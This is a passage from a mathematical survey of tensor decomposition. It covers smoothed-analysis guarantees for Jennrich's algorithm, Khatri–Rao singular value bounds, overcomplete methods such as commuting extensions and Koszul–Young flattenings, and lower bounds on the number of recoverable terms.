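When eigenvalues are nearly equal, small errors in the data can change the eigenvectors a lot. If the directions of the $w_i$ differ by at least $\delta$, random $a$ and $b$ will very likely separate the eigenvalues by an inverse polynomial amount. This separation also ensures that the noisy matrix, which is not symmetric, still has a full set of eigenvectors. Vijayaraghavan states the resulting guarantee for $U$ and $V$ with condition number (the ratio of largest to smallest singular value) at most $\kappa$. If each entry of $E$ is below $\varepsilon\|T\|$ divided by a fixed polynomial in $\kappa$, $1/\delta$ and the dimensions, the algorithm returns every term to within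 $\varepsilon\|T\|$.

Koiran and Saha (2024), in *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time*, reconcile this with the theorem of Beltrán and colleagues that pencil-based algorithms are unstable on some tensors. The main difference, they say, is that the theorem covers only deterministic algorithms. An adversary can build a bad tensor for one fixed choice of $a$ and $b$, but not a tensor that is bad for most random choices. Their version of Jennrich's algorithm handles symmetric third-order tensors with linearly independent factors. For polynomially small target errors and well-conditioned factors, it needs $O(n^3)$ arithmetic operations, which is linear in the number of tensor entries.

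Koiran and Saha measure conditioning by $\|U\|_F^2 + \|U^\dagger\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. They prove that after a Gaussian perturbation with standard deviation $\sigma$, this quantity is, with high probability, at most a polynomial in $n$, $\|U\|$, $\sigma$ and $1/\sigma$. The noise tolerance they prove is only inverse quasi-polynomial, meaning its exponent grows with a power of a logarithm, but they expect a closer analysis to improve it. Their current analysis assumes exact arithmetic. For exactly $n$ factors, *Complete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time and Polylogarithmic Precision* (Koiran and Saha, 2022) had already shown that the number of bits of precision need only grow like a power of a logarithm.

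### From order five to order three

Jennrich's algorithm cannot find more than $n$ terms in an $n \times n \times n$ tensor, because the $u_i$ must be linearly independent. A tensor of higher order leaves more room. For a fifth-order tensor, merging the first two indices and the next two gives an $n^2 \times n^2 \times n$ tensor with factor matrices

$$A^{(1)} \odot A^{(2)}, \qquad A^{(3)} \odot A^{(4)}, \qquad A^{(5)},$$

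where $\odot$ is the Khatri–Rao product. The first two matrices have columns with $n^2$ coordinates, so up to $n^2$ columns could be independent.

An adversary can prevent this by making the $i$-th column of every matrix $(1, t_i, t_i^2, \dots, t_i^{n-1})$, with different numbers $t_i$ between $0$ and $1$. Any $n$ such columns are linearly independent, so each matrix has the highest possible Kruskal rank. But the $i$-th column of a Khatri–Rao product contains only the powers $t_i^0, \dots, t_i^{2n-2}$, so for $n = 100$ the columns span only $199$ of the $10{,}000$ dimensions. The rank-one terms of the full tensor span at most $496$ dimensions. A decomposition with more than $496$ terms is therefore not unique, because the terms are linearly dependent and we can change their weights without changing the sum.

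The Kruskal rank of $A \odot B$ is at least $k_A + k_B - 1$, or the number of columns if that is smaller, so no example with more than $2n-1$ columns can have a lower Kruskal rank. For generic factors it is at least $k_A k_B$, or again the number of columns if that is smaller. Bhaskara and colleagues proved that the robust Kruskal rank also multiplies after a random perturbation, provided the number of columns is at most a constant fraction of the number of rows.

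The other conditions for Jennrich's algorithm are easy to meet. The factors have bounded length, which limits the largest singular values, and the noise makes the column directions of $A^{(5)}$ differ by at least about $\rho/n$ with high probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest singular values of the two Khatri–Rao products.

### The leave-one-out distance

A Khatri–Rao product with $5{,}000$ columns and $n = 100$ has $50$ million entries but only one million independent random numbers behind them, so standard results on matrices with independent entries do not apply. The proof replaces the smallest singular value of a matrix $A$ with $R$ columns by the leave-one-out distance

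$$d(A) = \min_i \operatorname{dist}\big(A_i,\ \operatorname{span}\{A_j : j \ne i\}\big).$$

The two quantities differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt R$:

$$\frac{d(A)}{\sqrt R} \le \sigma_{\min}(A) \le d(A).$$

For the lower bound, let $x$ be a unit vector with $\|Ax\| = \sigma_{\min}(A)$. Some coordinate satisfies $|x_i| \ge 1/\sqrt R$. Dividing $Ax$ by $x_i$ gives $A_i$ plus a combination of the other columns, which has length at least $d(A)$, so $\sigma_{\min}(A) \ge |x_i|\,d(A) \ge d(A)/\sqrt R$. For the upper bound, let $A_j$ be the column closest to the span of the others. Subtracting its nearest point in that span gives a vector $Ay$ of length $d(A)$. Since $y_j = 1$, $y$ has length at least one, so $\sigma_{\min}(A) \le d(A)$.

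The noise in one column $\tilde x \otimes \tilde y$ of the product of two perturbed matrices does not appear in the other columns, so we can treat their span as fixed. If there are at most $n^2/2$ columns, the orthogonal complement $W$ of that span has dimension at least $n^2/2$. We then only need to show that $\tilde x \otimes \tilde y$ almost always has a sizeable projection onto $W$, and add up the failure probabilities of all the columns.

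This is easy to show for a single vector $\tilde x$ and a subspace of dimension $\delta n$. The projected noise has $\delta n$ independent coordinates with standard deviation $\rho/\sqrt n$. The projection is shorter than $t\rho/\sqrt n$ only if each of these coordinates falls into an interval of width $2t\rho/\sqrt n$, and the probability that they all do is at most $(0.8\,t)^{\delta n}$.

With two vectors, choose $n \times n$ matrices $M_1, \dots, M_r$ in $W$. The inner product of $\tilde x \otimes \tilde y$ with $M_k$ is $\tilde x^T M_k \tilde y$, which for fixed $\tilde x$ is the inner product of $\tilde y$ with the vector $M_k^T \tilde x$. If these $r$ vectors are linearly independent by a definite margin, the noise in $\tilde y$ makes the $r$ inner products nearly independent, and the probability that none of them is large is about $e^{-r}$. Bhaskara and colleagues find about $\sqrt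 n/2$ matrices for which this works. Many columns of these matrices point in directions that the other matrices and the earlier columns do not cover, so the inner product of each such column with $\tilde x$ contains new randomness.

The argument fails if $W$ is too small. Suppose $W$ is the $n$-dimensional space of vectors $e_1 \otimes y$. The projection of $\tilde x \otimes \tilde y$ is then $\tilde x_1 \tilde y$, which is short whenever $\tilde x_1$ is close to zero. If the adversary sets $x_1 = 0$, then $|\tilde x_1|$ is below $t\rho/\sqrt n$ with probability about $0.8\,t$, however large $n$ is. The theorems therefore require a constant fraction of the dimensions to be left unused, so that failure is exponentially unlikely.

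### The first theorem in numbers

Bhaskara and colleagues combine these steps into the following theorem. Let $\ell$ be constant and

$$R \le \tfrac12\, n^{\lfloor (\ell-1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

If every entry of $E$ is at most $\varepsilon\,(\rho/n)^{3^\ell}$ for some $\varepsilon < 1$, an algorithm recovers every rank-one term to within $\varepsilon$ in time $n^{C3^\ell}$, where $C$ is a constant. The algorithm fails with probability at most $\exp(-C n^{1/3^\ell})$.

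For $\ell = 5$, $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the theorem allows $5{,}000$ terms, but the tolerated error is only $(\rho/n)^{3^5}\,\varepsilon = 10^{-729}\,\varepsilon$. If the tensor were an average over samples, that accuracy would require some $10^{1458}$ samples. The bound on the failure probability is $\exp(-1.02\,C)$, or 36% if $C = 1$, and $n$ would have to be $10^{243}$ for the bound to fall to $\exp(-10\,C)$. These bounds are polynomial in $n$ and $1/\rho$ only because $\ell$, and therefore the exponent $3^\ell = 243$, stays fixed as $n$ grows.

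The general formula gives a much weaker guarantee than the method allows. A fifth-order tensor only needs products of two matrices. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the smallest singular value of such a product is at least $\rho^2$ divided by some fixed power of $n$, except with probability $\exp(-\sqrt n)$, which is about one in 22,000 for $n = 100$.

Some mixtures of Gaussians require exponentially many samples to learn. Even the loose theorem shows that, after a random shift of the means, polynomially many samples and polynomial time are enough to learn a mixture with far more components than dimensions. The dimension $n$ must be large, because in the plane two coordinates of noise per mean cannot make failure exponentially unlikely.

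### Better bounds and other kinds of noise

Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons*, improved the exponents and allowed noise that is not Gaussian. Their only assumption is that each coordinate, given all the others, falls into any chosen interval of half-width $\delta$ with probability at most $p$. For a Khatri–Rao product of $\ell$ matrices with at most $(cn)^\ell$ columns, where $c < 1$, they prove

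$$\Pr\big[\sigma_{\min} < (\delta/n)^\ell\big] \le n^{2\ell}\, p^{(1-c)n} .$$

This formula has no unspecified constants, so we can apply it to the example with $n = 100$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $5{,}000$ columns. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $0.01$, so for $\delta = 0.001$ we can take $p = 0.08$. The smallest singular value is then at least $10^{-10}$, except with probability below $10^{-24}$.

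Their proof for one factor resembles Gaussian elimination. If $W$ has dimension $m$, then after reordering the coordinates, it contains vectors $T_1, \dots, T_m$ such that $T_k$ has zeros before position $k$, entry $1$ in position $k$, and no entry larger than $1$ in absolute value. Suppose the coordinates of the random vector $\chi$ are revealed from last to first. Once those after $\chi_k$ are known, $T_k \cdot \chi$ equals $\chi_k$ plus a known number, so $|T_k \cdot \chi| < \delta$ only if $\chi_k$ falls in a particular interval. This happens with probability at most $p$ regardless of the coordinates already revealed, so all $m$ products are small with probability at most $p^m$. For several factors, Anari and colleagues arrange the positions of the leading entries in a tree.

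The result also covers factors whose entries are all $0$ or $1$. There are only finitely many such lists, so they have measure zero and a generic theorem could fail for all of them. Anari and colleagues needed this case for a problem from neuroscience. Groups of neurons that respond to different concepts overlap, and the task is to reconstruct the full pattern of overlaps from the sizes of intersections of only a few groups at a time. The adversary chooses all the memberships, and each then flips independently with probability $q$. The guarantee needs fairly large $n$. For $\ell = 2$, $q = 0.1$ and $n^2/4$ columns, the bound on the failure probability drops below one only near $n = 470$.

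Using this improvement, Vijayaraghavan states a version of the decomposition theorem that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon/(n/\rho)^{O(\ell)}$ and fails with probability $\exp(-\Omega(n))$, so the exponent of $n/\rho$ grows in proportion to $\ell$ instead of $3^\ell$. The failure probability has the best possible dependence on $n$, but the right power of $n$ in the singular value is unknown.

The factor $\rho^\ell$ cannot be avoided. Suppose that $\ell = 2$ and the adversary makes all columns of each matrix identical. Each column of the perturbed Khatri–Rao product is then the sum of a common part, terms with one noise vector, and a product of two noise vectors with length about $\rho^2$. A combination of columns cancels everything except the products of two noise vectors if its coefficients satisfy $2n + 1$ linear conditions. With $n = 100$ there are only 201 conditions on $5{,}000$ coefficients,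 so such combinations exist, and the smallest singular value is at most about $\rho^2 = 0.01$.

In most statistical applications the tensor is symmetric, so all the factors of a term are the same vector with the same noise. The earlier proofs split the coordinates into $\ell$ blocks and treated them as separate vectors, which reduces the number of columns by a factor exponential in $\ell$. In the decoupling paper, Bhaskara and colleagues avoid this loss. For $\ell = 2$, an identity shows how independence can be recovered. Split the noise into two independent parts $g_1$ and $g_2$, and let $z = x + g_1$. Then

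$$(z + g_2)^{\otimes 2} - (z - g_2)^{\otimes 2} = 2\,(z \otimes g_2 + g_2 \otimes z).$$

The vectors $z + g_2$ and $z - g_2$ have the same distribution. If both squares had a tiny projection onto $W$, the right-hand side would also have a tiny projection, which is very unlikely because $z$ and $g_2$ are independent. The argument must still show that a single projection is unlikely to be small, and for steps of this kind the paper uses a correlation inequality for polynomials. The result allows the number of columns $\tilde x_i^{\otimes \ell}$ to be nearly the dimension of the space of symmetric tensors.

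A second theorem in the same paper allows one perturbed vector to appear in several columns, as long as the columns do not overlap too much. The theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning hidden Markov models with far more states than observed features, if each state leads to few others and the transition matrix is well conditioned. It also gives a noise-tolerant algorithm for decomposing tensors of order $2\ell$ with up to a constant times $n^\ell$ terms.

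*New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound for products of two matrices differently. The classical approach tests $\|A\alpha\|$ on a fine grid of unit vectors $\alpha$ and adds up the failure probabilities. For $n^2/4$ columns, the grid has about $\exp(n^2/4)$ points, which is too many if the noise of only one column is used, because that lowers the failure probability at each point only to about $\exp(-n)$. But a vector $\alpha$ with $k$ sizeable entries combines the noise of $k$ columns, which lowers its failure probability to about $\exp(-kn)$ for $k \le n$. The proof therefore uses a hierarchy of grids, sorted by the number of sizeable entries in $\alpha$.

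All of these bounds treat $\ell$ as a constant. *Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (2025) describes an effect, called overwhelming orthogonality, that makes an exponential dependence on $\ell$ unavoidable in the worst case for a related problem. If each of $\ell$ vectors has two random $\pm 1$ entries, the inner product of their tensor product with the all-ones vector is a product of $\ell$ sums, each of which is zero with probability one half. The inner product is non-zero with probability $2^{-\ell}$, about one in a million for $\ell = 20$, so detecting that the all-ones vector is not zero takes around $2^\ell$ such inner products.

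### Converting generic statements

A generic theorem holds for all factors except those at which some polynomial $P$ in their entries is zero. Two general methods turn such a theorem into a statement about probabilities.

The first method bounds the volume of a tube around the zeros of $P$, meaning the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of a zero. A nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ in one variable has at most $D$ real zeros, so the tube has total length at most $2D\varepsilon$. Similarly, in $N$ dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius $\rho$ is in the tube with probability at most of order $ND\varepsilon/\rho$. For $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensors with 35 terms, the factors have 1,050 coordinates in total, and a determinant in the computer proof of generic uniqueness has degree 1,960. If the constant in the bound is one, at least 99% of perturbations stay at least about $5 \cdot 10^{-9}\rho$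 away from the zeros of that determinant.

However, recovery can be sensitive to noise in the data even when the factors are far from the exceptional ones. For an unstructured square matrix, distance and noise tolerance agree, because the smallest singular value equals the distance to the nearest singular matrix. But the nearest singular matrix to a Khatri–Rao product need not be a Khatri–Rao product, so the product can be close to singular even when no small change to the factors would make it singular.

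The second method bounds the size of $P$ itself. The Carbery–Wright inequality implies that for a polynomial of degree $D$ in Gaussian variables,

$$\Pr\big[\,|P| < \varepsilon\,\|P\|_2\,\big] \le C D\, \varepsilon^{1/D},$$

where $\|P\|_2$ is the root mean square of $P$ and $C$ is a constant. The exponent $1/D$ is necessary in general, since $|x^D| < \varepsilon$ whenever $|x| < \varepsilon^{1/D}$. So every generic statement with a known polynomial does convert into a smoothed one, but a high degree makes the result useless. For $D = 1{,}960$ and a failure probability of 1%, the bound with $C = 1$ guarantees only that $|P|$ is above about $10^{-10{,}000}\,\|P\|_2$. The root mean square can be tiny as well, because the leading terms of $P$ shrink like $\rho^D$.

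The leave-one-out distance avoids the determinant, whose degree grows with the number of columns. A projection of $\tilde x \otimes \tilde y$ onto one direction is a polynomial of degree two, regardless of the number of columns. The Carbery–Wright inequality then gives an inverse polynomial bound, but this bound depends strongly on the allowed failure probability. In the example with $5{,}000$ columns, again with $C = 1$, the smallest singular value is at least about $10^{-18}$ with probability 99%. If the failure probability must be $10^{-24}$, the guaranteed lower bound drops to about $10^{-62}$, while the bound of Anari and colleagues gives $10^{-10}$.

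A small failure probability matters because the perturbation is "one-shot", as Bhaskara and colleagues write in the smoothed-analysis paper. The analyst can rerun Jennrich's algorithm after an unlucky draw of $a$ and $b$, but cannot redraw an unlucky perturbation, because it is part of the data. Weak probability bounds also fail to control the average running time. In Vijayaraghavan's example, the smallest singular value is at least $\gamma$ with probability $1 - \sqrt\gamma$. If the running time is $1/\gamma$, it exceeds $t$ with probability up to $1/\sqrt t$, so its average can be infinite.

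Independent factors allow better bounds than general polynomials do. In Hu and Paouris (2024), in *Small Ball Probabilities for Simple Random Tensors*, the probability that the projection of a product of $\ell$ independent random vectors onto one direction is below $\varepsilon$ is at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(\ell-1)!}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{\ell-1},$$

up to constants. For $\ell = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, this is about one in a million, while the Carbery–Wright bound is 5%. Hu and Paouris show that for some subspaces of dimension up to $n$ their bound is nearly the best possible. For most random subspaces the probability is much smaller, but in a decomposition problem the adversary influences the subspace, so we cannot assume that it is random.

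Exponentially small failure probabilities require many different polynomials. In the decoupling paper, Bhaskara and colleagues prove that if $\delta n^\ell$ polynomials of degree $\ell$ are sufficiently different, they are all small with probability at most $\varepsilon^{\Omega(\delta n)}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/\ell}$. Third-order tensors near the parameter limit have too few free dimensions to supply that many polynomials. For 35 terms in a $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensor, the tangent spaces leave only 20 of the 1,000 dimensions free, and at the highest rank below the limit, the free fraction shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

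Two examples in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* show that turning a generic guarantee into one for perturbed inputs requires a separate proof in each case. One is an algorithm for a problem from quantum information, certifying that a linear space of matrices contains no rank-one matrix. Earlier work had shown only that the algorithm succeeds for generic spaces. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that if the dimension of a perturbed space is a small enough fraction of the full matrix space's dimension, the perturbed space is at least an inverse polynomial distance from every rank-one matrix of unit length, and that the algorithm can certify this.

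The other example is decomposing a polynomial into a sum of cubes of quadratics. An algorithm was known to work for random quadratics. An earlier version of the paper claimed a smoothed guarantee, but the proof contained an error, and the corrected version lists the claim as unproven. The analysis for random inputs shows that a certain matrix stays close to its average, which is well conditioned. That approach does not extend to the smoothed model because the adversary's choice of factors makes it hard to bound the deviation from the average.

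## How many factors does each guarantee allow?

An $n \times n \times n$ tensor with generic factors has a unique decomposition even with far more than $n$ terms. Jennrich's algorithm can find up to $n$ terms, and for decades no efficient method for generic factors found more. Kothari and colleagues report that Chen and Rademacher reached $n + k$ terms in 2022, with a running time exponential in $k$, and that Pascal Koiran reached $4n/3$ in 2024. Kothari, Moitra and Wein then reached $(2-\varepsilon)n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If the factors are random, efficient algorithms can handle about $n^{3/2}$ terms.

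| Guarantee | Largest number of terms | $n = 1{,}000$ | Efficient algorithm | Noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed recovery (Bhaskara and colleagues) | $n/2$ | 500 | yes | yes |
| Jennrich's algorithm | $n$ | 1,000 | yes | yes, for well-conditioned factors |
| Koiran's algorithm, generic factors | $4n/3$ | 1,333 | yes | no proven tolerance |
| Kruskal's theorem, factors in general position | $3n/2 - 1$ | 1,499 | yes, for exact tensors | yes for uniqueness, not for the fast algorithm |
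| Kothari and colleagues, generic factors | $(2-\varepsilon)n$ | approaching 2,000 | yes | no proven tolerance |
| Random factors | $n^{3/2}$, up to logarithms | about 31,600 | yes | depends on the algorithm |
| Generic uniqueness | just below $n^3/(3n-2)$ | 333,554 | none known | no stated bound |

The entry "approaching 2,000" describes what happens as $n$ grows, not a theorem for $n = 1{,}000$. The explicit condition that Kothari and colleagues prove is

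$$r \le 2n\Big(1 - \frac4q\Big) - \frac{q^3}{4},$$

where $q \ge 18$ is the number of slices the algorithm uses. For $n = 1{,}000$ this allows only 97 terms. The bound overtakes Jennrich's algorithm when $n$ is above about 2,600, and Kruskal's theorem when $n$ is above about 19,400. At $n = 1{,}000$, the highest proven limit for efficient recovery of generic factors is therefore 1,499, from Sivan's algorithm for Kruskal's condition.

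In the smoothed setting, the factors remain recoverable beyond 500 terms if we don't require a fast algorithm. After a random perturbation, the probability that a given set of $0.9n$ columns is badly conditioned is so small that its sum over all such sets is still negligible. The robust version of Kruskal's theorem then covers about $1.35n$ terms.

### Commuting extensions

Jennrich's algorithm needs at least as many dimensions as terms. When there are too few, Koiran's method adds dimensions by treating each slice as a corner block of a larger matrix whose other entries are unknown.

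Write the slices as $T_k = A D_k B^T$ with $r > n$ terms, and suppose that $T_1$ is the identity. (If $T_1$ is merely invertible, multiplying every slice by its inverse achieves this.) Then $(A D_1) B^T = I$, so we can add $r - n$ rows to $A D_1$ to form an invertible $r \times r$ matrix $P$ whose inverse has $B^T$ as its first $n$ columns. Each slice $T_k$ is the upper left block of

$$Z_k = P D_k D_1^{-1} P^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} T_k & E_k \\ F_k & G_k \end{pmatrix}.$$

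The matrices $Z_k$ commute because they are diagonal in the same basis. Together they form a tensor with $r$ terms and enough dimensions for Jennrich's algorithm. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (Koiran and Oliveira, 2025) describes Koiran's algorithm as Jennrich's algorithm applied to such an auxiliary tensor.

Only the blocks $T_k$ are visible, but they contain information about the others. Comparing the upper left blocks of $Z_k Z_l$ and $Z_l Z_k$ gives

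$$T_k T_l - T_l T_k = E_l F_k - E_k F_l .$$

For generic factors, the columns of the left-hand side span the same space as the columns of $E_k$ and $E_l$ together. The spaces for the pairs $(2,3)$ and $(2,4)$ therefore intersect in the column space of $E_2$, as long as the column spaces of $E_2$, $E_3$ and $E_4$ are independent. These three column spaces each have dimension $r - n$, so they can be independent in $n$ dimensions only if $3(r-n) \le n$, that is, $r \le 4n/3$. This is also why four slices are enough. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 1{,}333$, the three spaces have dimension 333 each.

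Koiran and Oliveira have since generalised Jennrich's algorithm to tensors in which some terms share a third vector. Their version returns the sum of those terms as one matrix times the common vector, which avoids the rotation problem. They expect using it on the auxiliary tensor to make Koiran's method apply more widely.

### Flattenings that detect rank

Kothari and colleagues begin with the easier task of finding only the number of terms. They use a flattening, a rule that turns a tensor into a matrix. The simplest flattening stacks the $n$ slices into an $n^2 \times n$ matrix. Each generic term adds one to the rank of this matrix until the rank reaches $n$. After that, more terms don't change it.

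Volker Strassen found a better flattening in 1983. It arranges three slices in a $3n \times 3n$ matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & T_3 & -T_2 \\ -T_3 & 0 & T_1 \\ T_2 & -T_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a single term $a \otimes b \otimes c$, each slice is $a_i\, bc^T$, so $M$ is the Kronecker product of a $3 \times 3$ matrix built from $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and $bc^T$. Up to sign, the $3 \times 3$ matrix computes the cross product with $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$. It sends only multiples of this vector to zero, so it has rank two, and each term contributes rank two to $M$. Since $M$ has rank at most $3n$, these contributions can add up for at most $3n/2$ terms. In a 2018 thesis, Madalina Persu proved that this flattening detects the rank of generic tensors up to that limit.

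Koszul–Young flattenings extend the pattern to $2p+1$ slices. A set $S$ of $p$ slices and an index $j$ label each row of $M$, and a set $U$ of $p+1$ slices and an index $k$ label each column. The entry is $\pm T_{ijk}$ if $U$ consists of $S$ and one further slice $i$, and zero otherwise. The matrix has $\binom{2p+1}{p} n$ rows and equally many columns, and each term contributes rank $\binom{2p}{p}$. Dividing the two numbers gives the most terms that could fit:

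$$\Big(2 - \frac{1}{p+1}\Big) n .$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and five slices ($p = 2$), $M$ is a $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ matrix and each term contributes rank six. A tensor with 1,100 generic terms gives a matrix of rank 6,600, and dividing by six recovers the number of terms. Allowing 1,900 terms, closer to $2n$, requires 19 slices and a matrix with 92 million rows. This growth in matrix size is why the running time is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

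The same matrix also leads to the factors:

1. **Restrict the column space.** Keep only the vectors in the column space of $M$ that are zero in every row whose set $S$ includes a slice after the first $p+1$. For generic factors, these vectors correspond to the combinations of $r$ rank-one matrices $d_i b_i^T$, where $d_i$ consists of the first $p+1$ entries of $a_i$.
2. **Find the rank-one matrices.** A separate algorithm extracts the individual matrices $d_i b_i^T$ from this space.
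3. **Swap two indices.** Exchanging the roles of the $b_i$ and the $c_i$ and repeating the procedure gives each $c_i$ together with some entries of $a_i$. These entries show which $b_i$ and $c_i$ belong to the same term.
4. **Solve for the rest.** A linear system then determines all the $a_i$.

Kothari and colleagues list eleven conditions on the factors under which this works, most of them about the ranks of explicit matrices. A computer can check the conditions efficiently when $q$ is fixed. If they hold, the decomposition is unique.

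### Random factors

The near-orthogonality of random factors makes each term stand out. For unit vectors $x, y, z$, let

$$f(x,y,z) = \sum_i (a_i \cdot x)(b_i \cdot y)(c_i \cdot z),$$

which we can compute from $T$ without knowing the factors. If the factors are random unit vectors, then at $(a_1,b_1,c_1)$ the first term contributes $1$, while every other term contributes a product of three numbers of size about $1/\sqrt n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 terms, these other contributions have random signs and typically add up to only about $0.003$. Kothari and colleagues note that algorithms for random factors rely on the largest values of $f$ lying near the true factors.

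Finding those maxima directly is hard, so sum-of-squares methods solve a convex problem instead. Its unknowns are numbers treated as averages of products of coordinates, as if $x$, $y$ and $z$ were drawn from a probability distribution. One constraint is that the "average" of the square of any low-degree polynomial cannot be negative. A semidefinite program finds numbers that satisfy the constraints and give $f$ a large "average", and a further step extracts the factors from them. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, reduced the running time for random overcomplete third-order tensors from quasi-polynomial to polynomial.

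This strategy fails for smoothed factors. Suppose the adversary sets every vector in 1,000 terms to the same unit vector $u$, and the perturbation then moves each vector by a distance of $0.1$. Then $f$ is about 1,000 at $x = y = z = u$ but only about 985 at the factors of any one term, scaled to unit length. The maximum therefore lies near $u$ and does not identify a factor. Smaller perturbations make the peaks of the separate terms even harder to distinguish.

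The approach does not require exact data, because a measurement error tensor that is small in every direction $x \otimes y \otimes z$ changes $f$ only slightly everywhere. How much error an algorithm can tolerate depends on how it extracts the factors.

### Fourth-order tensors

A fourth index allows many more terms. Merging the indices in pairs turns an $n \times n \times n \times n$ tensor into the $n^2 \times n^2$ matrix

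$$\sum_i (a_i \otimes b_i)(c_i \otimes d_i)^T ,$$

whose rank equals the number of terms for generic factors, up to $n^2$. If we read the vectors in its column space as $n \times n$ matrices, that space consists of all combinations of the rank-one matrices $a_i b_i^T$. The problem is again to find the rank-one matrices in a linear space, as in the second step above.

Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan gave an algorithm for this problem in 2023. A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its $2 \times 2$ minors are zero. For a combination $x_1 V_1 + \dots + x_R V_R$ of basis matrices, setting each minor to zero gives a quadratic equation in the coefficients. The algorithm treats every product $x_i x_j$ as a separate unknown, so the equations become linear. Each rank-one matrix in the space gives one solution. If every solution is a linear combination of these, Jennrich's algorithm can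 separate them.

FOOBI, an older method from signal processing, relies on closely related ideas. Its inventors claimed in 2007 that it decomposes generic fourth-order tensors with up to $n(n+1)/2$ terms. *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (Dastidar, Weicht and Wein, 2025) recounts that Johnston and coauthors found an error in the proof and established a smaller limit of $(n-1)^2/4$. The 2025 paper raises the limit to $(n-2)^2/2$, which nearly restores the original claim. For $n = 1{,}000$, the three limits are 500,500, 249,500 and 498,002.

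The method cannot handle many more terms without more equations. There are about $R^2/2$ unknown products and $n^4/4$ minors, so unwanted solutions must appear once $R$ exceeds about $n^2/\sqrt2$, or 707,000 for $n = 1{,}000$. Numerical experiments by Dastidar and colleagues suggest that the algorithm works up to this value of $R$. Their improvement does not raise the limit on the number of terms for $n \times n \times n$ tensors, because the search for rank-one matrices does not set that limit.

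Another approach, for symmetric fourth-order tensors, treats the given entries as part of a larger table of moments and solves for the missing ones. This generally means solving polynomial equations, but Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, proved that linear equations are enough for generic tensors of dimension $n+1$ with up to $2n+1$ terms. They conjecture that the same holds for up to a constant times $n^2$ terms, and computer proofs confirm the conjecture for $n$ from 2 to 17.

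### What the lower bounds exclude

The flattenings above detect rank because the ranks of the flattened terms add up. Kothari and colleagues proved that no linear flattening of $n \times n \times n$ tensors can have this property beyond $6n+2$ generic terms, which left open the range between $2n$ and $6n$. In October 2026, Lovitz closed this gap in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier*, with proofs obtained with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The limit is $2n - 2$ terms, or 1,998 for $n = 1{,}000$, and a Koszul flattening reaches it when $n$ is odd.

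The proof compares two averages. Suppose that a linear flattening produces an invertible $N \times N$ matrix for some tensor, and a matrix of rank at most $m$ for every rank-one tensor. The ranks of $r$ terms can add up only if $r \le N/m$. Lovitz first shows that we can normalise the flattening so that no row or column direction of the output dominates. Let $\sigma_j$ be the singular values of the matrix for $x \otimes y \otimes z$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are independent random unit vectors. Then the average of $\sum \sigma_j^2$ is $N/n^3$, while the average of $\sum \sigma_j^4$ is at most $2N/(n^4(n+1))$. At most $m$ singular values are non-zero, so $(\sum \sigma_j^2)^2 \le m \sum \sigma_j^4$. Taking averages gives

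$$\frac{N^2}{n^6} \le \frac{2mN}{n^4(n+1)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac Nm \le \frac{2n^2}{n+1} = 2n - 2 + \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

This bound does not cover flattenings whose entries are nonlinear in $T$. For entries of degree $d$, Kothari and colleagues show that a corresponding form of additivity stops at $64d^2n$ terms. This limit is linear in $n$, but its constant is large. For $n = 1{,}000$, it allows 256,000 terms when $d = 2$ and 576,000 when $d = 3$, and the second number is above the parameter limit for uniqueness. *Nonlinear methods for tensors* (2026) constructs nonlinear flattenings, including one that turns a rank-$r$ tensor into a matrix of rank at most $r(r-1)(n-2)$. If the matrix has a higher rank, the tensor's border rank is above $r$.

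The bounds also don't rule out a flattening whose rank depends non-additively on the number of terms, or algorithms that use no flattening. But Kothari and colleagues observe that commuting extensions also seem to have a natural breaking point at $2n$. In UC Davis' *Recent Advances in Tensor Decomposition*, Wein suspects that $2n$ may be a barrier for every fast algorithm on generic third-order tensors, but allows that a completely different strategy could break it.

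For random factors, the evidence suggests a much higher limit. Wein proved in 2023 that estimators built from low-degree polynomials in the tensor's entries fail beyond about $n^{3/2}$ terms for third-order tensors, and beyond about $n^{k/2}$ for tensors of order $k$. Such polynomials can approximate many efficient algorithms, so Kothari and colleagues consider $n^{k/2}$ the likely limit for all efficient algorithms. For fourth-order tensors this limit is $n^2$, which the algorithms for generic factors already match up to a constant.

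Wein's theorem does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms that low-degree polynomials cannot simulate. Some methods that exploit exact arithmetic are of this kind, and Gaussian elimination is the standard example. This limit of the theorem matters for generic factors because most algorithms for recovering them assume exact data. An algorithm that succeeded on all generic third-order tensors with more than $n^{3/2}$ terms would also succeed on random ones with probability one, so it would have to be one that low-degree polynomials cannot simulate.

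### Noise above $n$ terms

In the example with 1,100 terms, the flattening has rank 6,600 if the tensor is exact, but almost any measurement error raises the rank to 10,000. An analyst would have to count the singular values above some threshold, which works only if the 6,600th is clearly larger than the error. The theorem of Kothari and colleagues guarantees only that this singular value is not zero.

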